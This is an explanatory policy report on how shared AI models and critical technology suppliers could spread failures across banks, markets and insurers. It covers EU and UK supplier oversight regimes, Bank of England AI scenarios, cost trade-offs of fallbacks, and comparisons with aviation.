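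A halt in one market can push selling into another. A fund that must raise $100 million today and can't sell its halted shares may sell government bonds instead, which lowers the price of bonds held by investors unconnected to the original trouble. A halt can also take away prices that other traders rely on. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders couldn't work out what some funds were worth while the shares inside them were paused, and those funds fell much further in price than the shares they held. Halting shares, options and futures together helps, but American exchanges can't halt trading abroad.

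### Shutting down a shared service

The Bank of England lists the precautionary shutdown of a shared service as one way disruption could reach several firms at once. Suppose an attacker has broken into one bank's account at a supplier that serves ten banks. Shutting down the whole service for a day would cost each bank $3 million, or $30 million in all. Leaving it on would cost $200 million if the attacker reached the other banks. The shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of the attacker reaching them is above 15 per cent.

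If the supplier can disconnect only the affected bank, the cost falls to $3 million, and acting makes sense at any chance above 1.5 per cent. Separating customers in advance therefore lets a supplier act sooner and on weaker evidence. But separation may not help if the fault is in a model that all the customers use.

The harm from a shutdown also depends on what the banks can do without the service. The Bank of England is considering whether firms should have a "stand-in facility", which would provide a minimum level of service, or be able to rebuild their systems from scratch in an isolated environment. For a bank that relies on AI to screen payments, the stand-in might be an older model plus fixed limits on payment size. It would wrongly block more customers, but most payments would still go through. Staff would also have to take time away from other work to practise using it.

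### Capital, cash and central-bank lending

Capital is the best protection against bad debts because it works whatever caused the loss. UK banks must hold a buffer equal to 2 per cent of their risk-weighted UK assets, so a bank with $50 billion of such assets would hold $1 billion. Regulators can release the buffer in a crisis so that banks can absorb losses without cutting lending. Shareholders expect a return on that money, and banks may charge borrowers more to provide that return.

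The capital that banks must hold against technical and human errors depends mainly on their income and, in some countries, on their past losses. Two similar banks could therefore face the same requirement even if one had its own lending model and the other shared a model with half the sector. Requiring more capital from the second bank would reflect the shared risk, but regulators would first need to know which models make the same mistakes.

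Cash and central-bank loans help sound banks that are waiting for payments or facing withdrawals, but they can't be used to screen payments, restore deleted records or find crews for aircraft. They also don't help applicants whom every lender wrongly rejects, since the banks record no loss. A central bank also can't safely accept loans as collateral if a faulty model may have approved them.

Guarantees can stop a run but leave other firms to pay for it. The American deposit insurer estimated that protecting uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had cost $16.3 billion, and charged it to about 110 other banking groups. They could afford the charge because they were healthy and had two years to pay. It would have been harder to collect if the failure of a shared AI model had already weakened them.

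### Which suppliers regulators oversee

Regulators can require a bank to manage its suppliers, but one bank has little influence over a company the size of Amazon. The EU therefore supervises some suppliers directly under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. To choose these suppliers, the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets collected firms' records of their technology contracts. They then assessed how important each supplier was and how easily firms could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

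In November 2025 the EU designated 19 technology suppliers as critical under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). FStech's *EU names 19 ‘critical’ tech providers under DORA* names eight of them. Three are the European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. The other five are IBM, the telecoms company Orange, the technology services firm Tata Consultancy Services, and two suppliers of financial data, Bloomberg and London Stock Exchange Group. No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on the list.

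The designated companies face yearly risk analyses, reporting duties and inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of supervisors at about 30, fewer than two for each supplier, although national authorities also send staff. Supervisors can fine a supplier that withholds information, but they can only recommend changes to its systems. If a supplier refuses, national regulators can as a last resort order banks to stop using it, but doing so with a large cloud provider could cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over American cloud companies.

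Officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that direct supervision of dedicated AI developers was likely, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Until then, the EU regulates them indirectly, through their customers. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) explains that the supervisors' July statement on advanced AI models places no new legal duties on developers. In it, the supervisors tell financial firms to keep an inventory of their AI components, assess how their systems depend on one another and prepare for several systems failing together. Banks then write these demands into their contracts with developers, though a small bank may have to accept whatever terms a large developer offers.

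Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury designates critical third parties and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them. The Treasury named four cloud providers in July 2026 and added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. By early December the government had met only the cloud part of that request, because none of the nine designated firms is a specialist AI developer.

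British regulators can demand information from designated suppliers and make rules for them, but only for the services the financial system depends on (UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). Suppliers must also assess their own compliance every year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. A bank that rents a language model through Microsoft's cloud therefore depends partly on a supervised company. But oversight of the cloud would not necessarily cover how another company trains the model or when that company changes it.

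British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). This should spare suppliers some duplicate work. Cooperation also matters in an emergency, because one country's order to isolate a service could cut off banks in another.

The United States appears to have no equivalent list. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and they have long used this power to inspect large technology suppliers. The law dates from a time when suppliers mostly sorted cheques and kept accounts, so how far it covers the developer of a general-purpose model is unclear. It also applies only to services for banks, while the states regulate insurers. The Commerce Department issued its June 2026 order to Anthropic under export law, not as part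 of financial supervision.

### Rehearsing an AI failure

The Bank of England set out three scenarios in July 2026 for what AI's ability to find security flaws could do to the financial system. In the mildest, defenders use AI well enough to stay ahead of attackers, but constant fixes strain firms and sometimes cause outages. In the second, large firms cope, and the danger comes from smaller shared suppliers, common software, energy and telecoms. In the worst, attackers get the best AI tools quickly, known flaws pile up, and suppliers can't help all their customers at once. This could disrupt payments and trading, and people might lose confidence before anyone knew how much damage there was.

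These descriptions of what might happen include no probabilities or estimated losses, and the Bank has not published results from a test based on them. The Treasury Committee had called for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor, replied for the Bank in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that it was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and studying how changes in AI investment and use could affect the economy and markets. Breeden also wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the system, but that the risk could grow rapidly.

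The Bank is working on Project Logos with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The project will let central banks watch agents based on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. It could test Kohli's conclusions with real models instead of fixed rules, especially if models from different developers traded in the same market.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the largest economies, began consulting in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI, including some related to cyber risk from the most advanced models. It had warned in 2024 that AI could increase dependence on a few suppliers, make markets move together, strengthen cyberattacks and spread errors from poor data or badly governed models. The Board can't impose its recommendations, so their effect will depend on national regulators.

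### The case against strict rules

A large supplier may be more reliable than the small ones that would replace it. Suppose ten banks share a supplier that is offline for two hours a year. Together they lose 20 hours of service. If each bank instead had its own supplier that was offline for ten hours a year, they would lose 100 hours. Customers would face five times as much downtime on average, although the ten banks would almost never all be offline at the same time.

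The large supplier is the better choice for work that can wait two hours, such as drafting letters. For payments the choice is less clear, because a customer who can't pay through one bank may be able to use another only if that one is working. Regulators could let firms share the large supplier but require a basic fallback for payments, which would probably cost less than breaking up the supplier.

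Spare capacity is also expensive. Suppose a bank would spend $4 million a year to keep a second fraud model tested and ready. Without it, the bank would have a serious outage every ten years that costs it $20 million, or $2 million a year on average, so it will decide against the second model. But if each outage also costs other firms $30 million, the average cost to everyone is $5 million a year, and the second model is worth having. A rule requiring one can then be justified even if every bank that objects has calculated its own costs correctly.

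Form3, one of the newly designated British suppliers, runs its payment services on several clouds at once, according to Wraight. This protects against the loss of one cloud, but it gives engineers more connections to maintain and more places to make a mistake. It also works better for software that gives the same answer everywhere than for AI models that need separate testing.

Rules can increase concentration too. The Bank of England notes that security costs already fall hardest on small firms, and a small AI supplier might struggle to answer every bank's questions about its systems. Banks may also take official supervision of a supplier as a sign that it is safe, and move more work to supervised suppliers. Partly to discourage this, both the EU and Britain leave financial firms responsible for their own suppliers. Regulators could avoid much of the cost by applying the strictest requirements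 only to services that many firms could not do without for a day, but most would need better records of which firms depend on which services.

### Airlines and insurers

Aviation regulators approve the software that flies an aircraft before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole model, as they did with the 737 MAX. Manufacturers also guard against shared faults by using computers of different designs. The Airbus A320 has two main kinds of flight-control computer, with different processors and separately written software, so that one programming error is unlikely to disable both. Knight and Leveson tested this method. It is expensive, but engineers can't stop an aircraft in flight to repair a fault.

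Airlines don't need approval for crew-scheduling and booking programs as they do for flight software, although failures in these programs caused the long disruptions at Southwest and Delta. Regulators mostly respond after a failure, by imposing fines and requiring refunds. Several airlines could therefore adopt the same AI scheduling system without the tests that a much smaller change to flight software would need.

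The EU and British supplier regimes cover insurers as well as banks. EU rules also require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. That calculation is reliable only if the insurer's estimate of how many claims could arrive together is reliable, and there is no long record of one model failing at thousands of customers on which to base that estimate. Insurers can limit their losses by capping what they pay for a single event, but their customers then bear the rest of the loss.

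In the United States, state guarantee funds pay many of a failed insurer's claims and then charge the surviving insurers. Yearly limits on these charges keep one insurer's failure from causing others to fail. If a shared pricing model made several insurers fail at once, the survivors would have to pay for longer, and policyholders might have to wait for their money.
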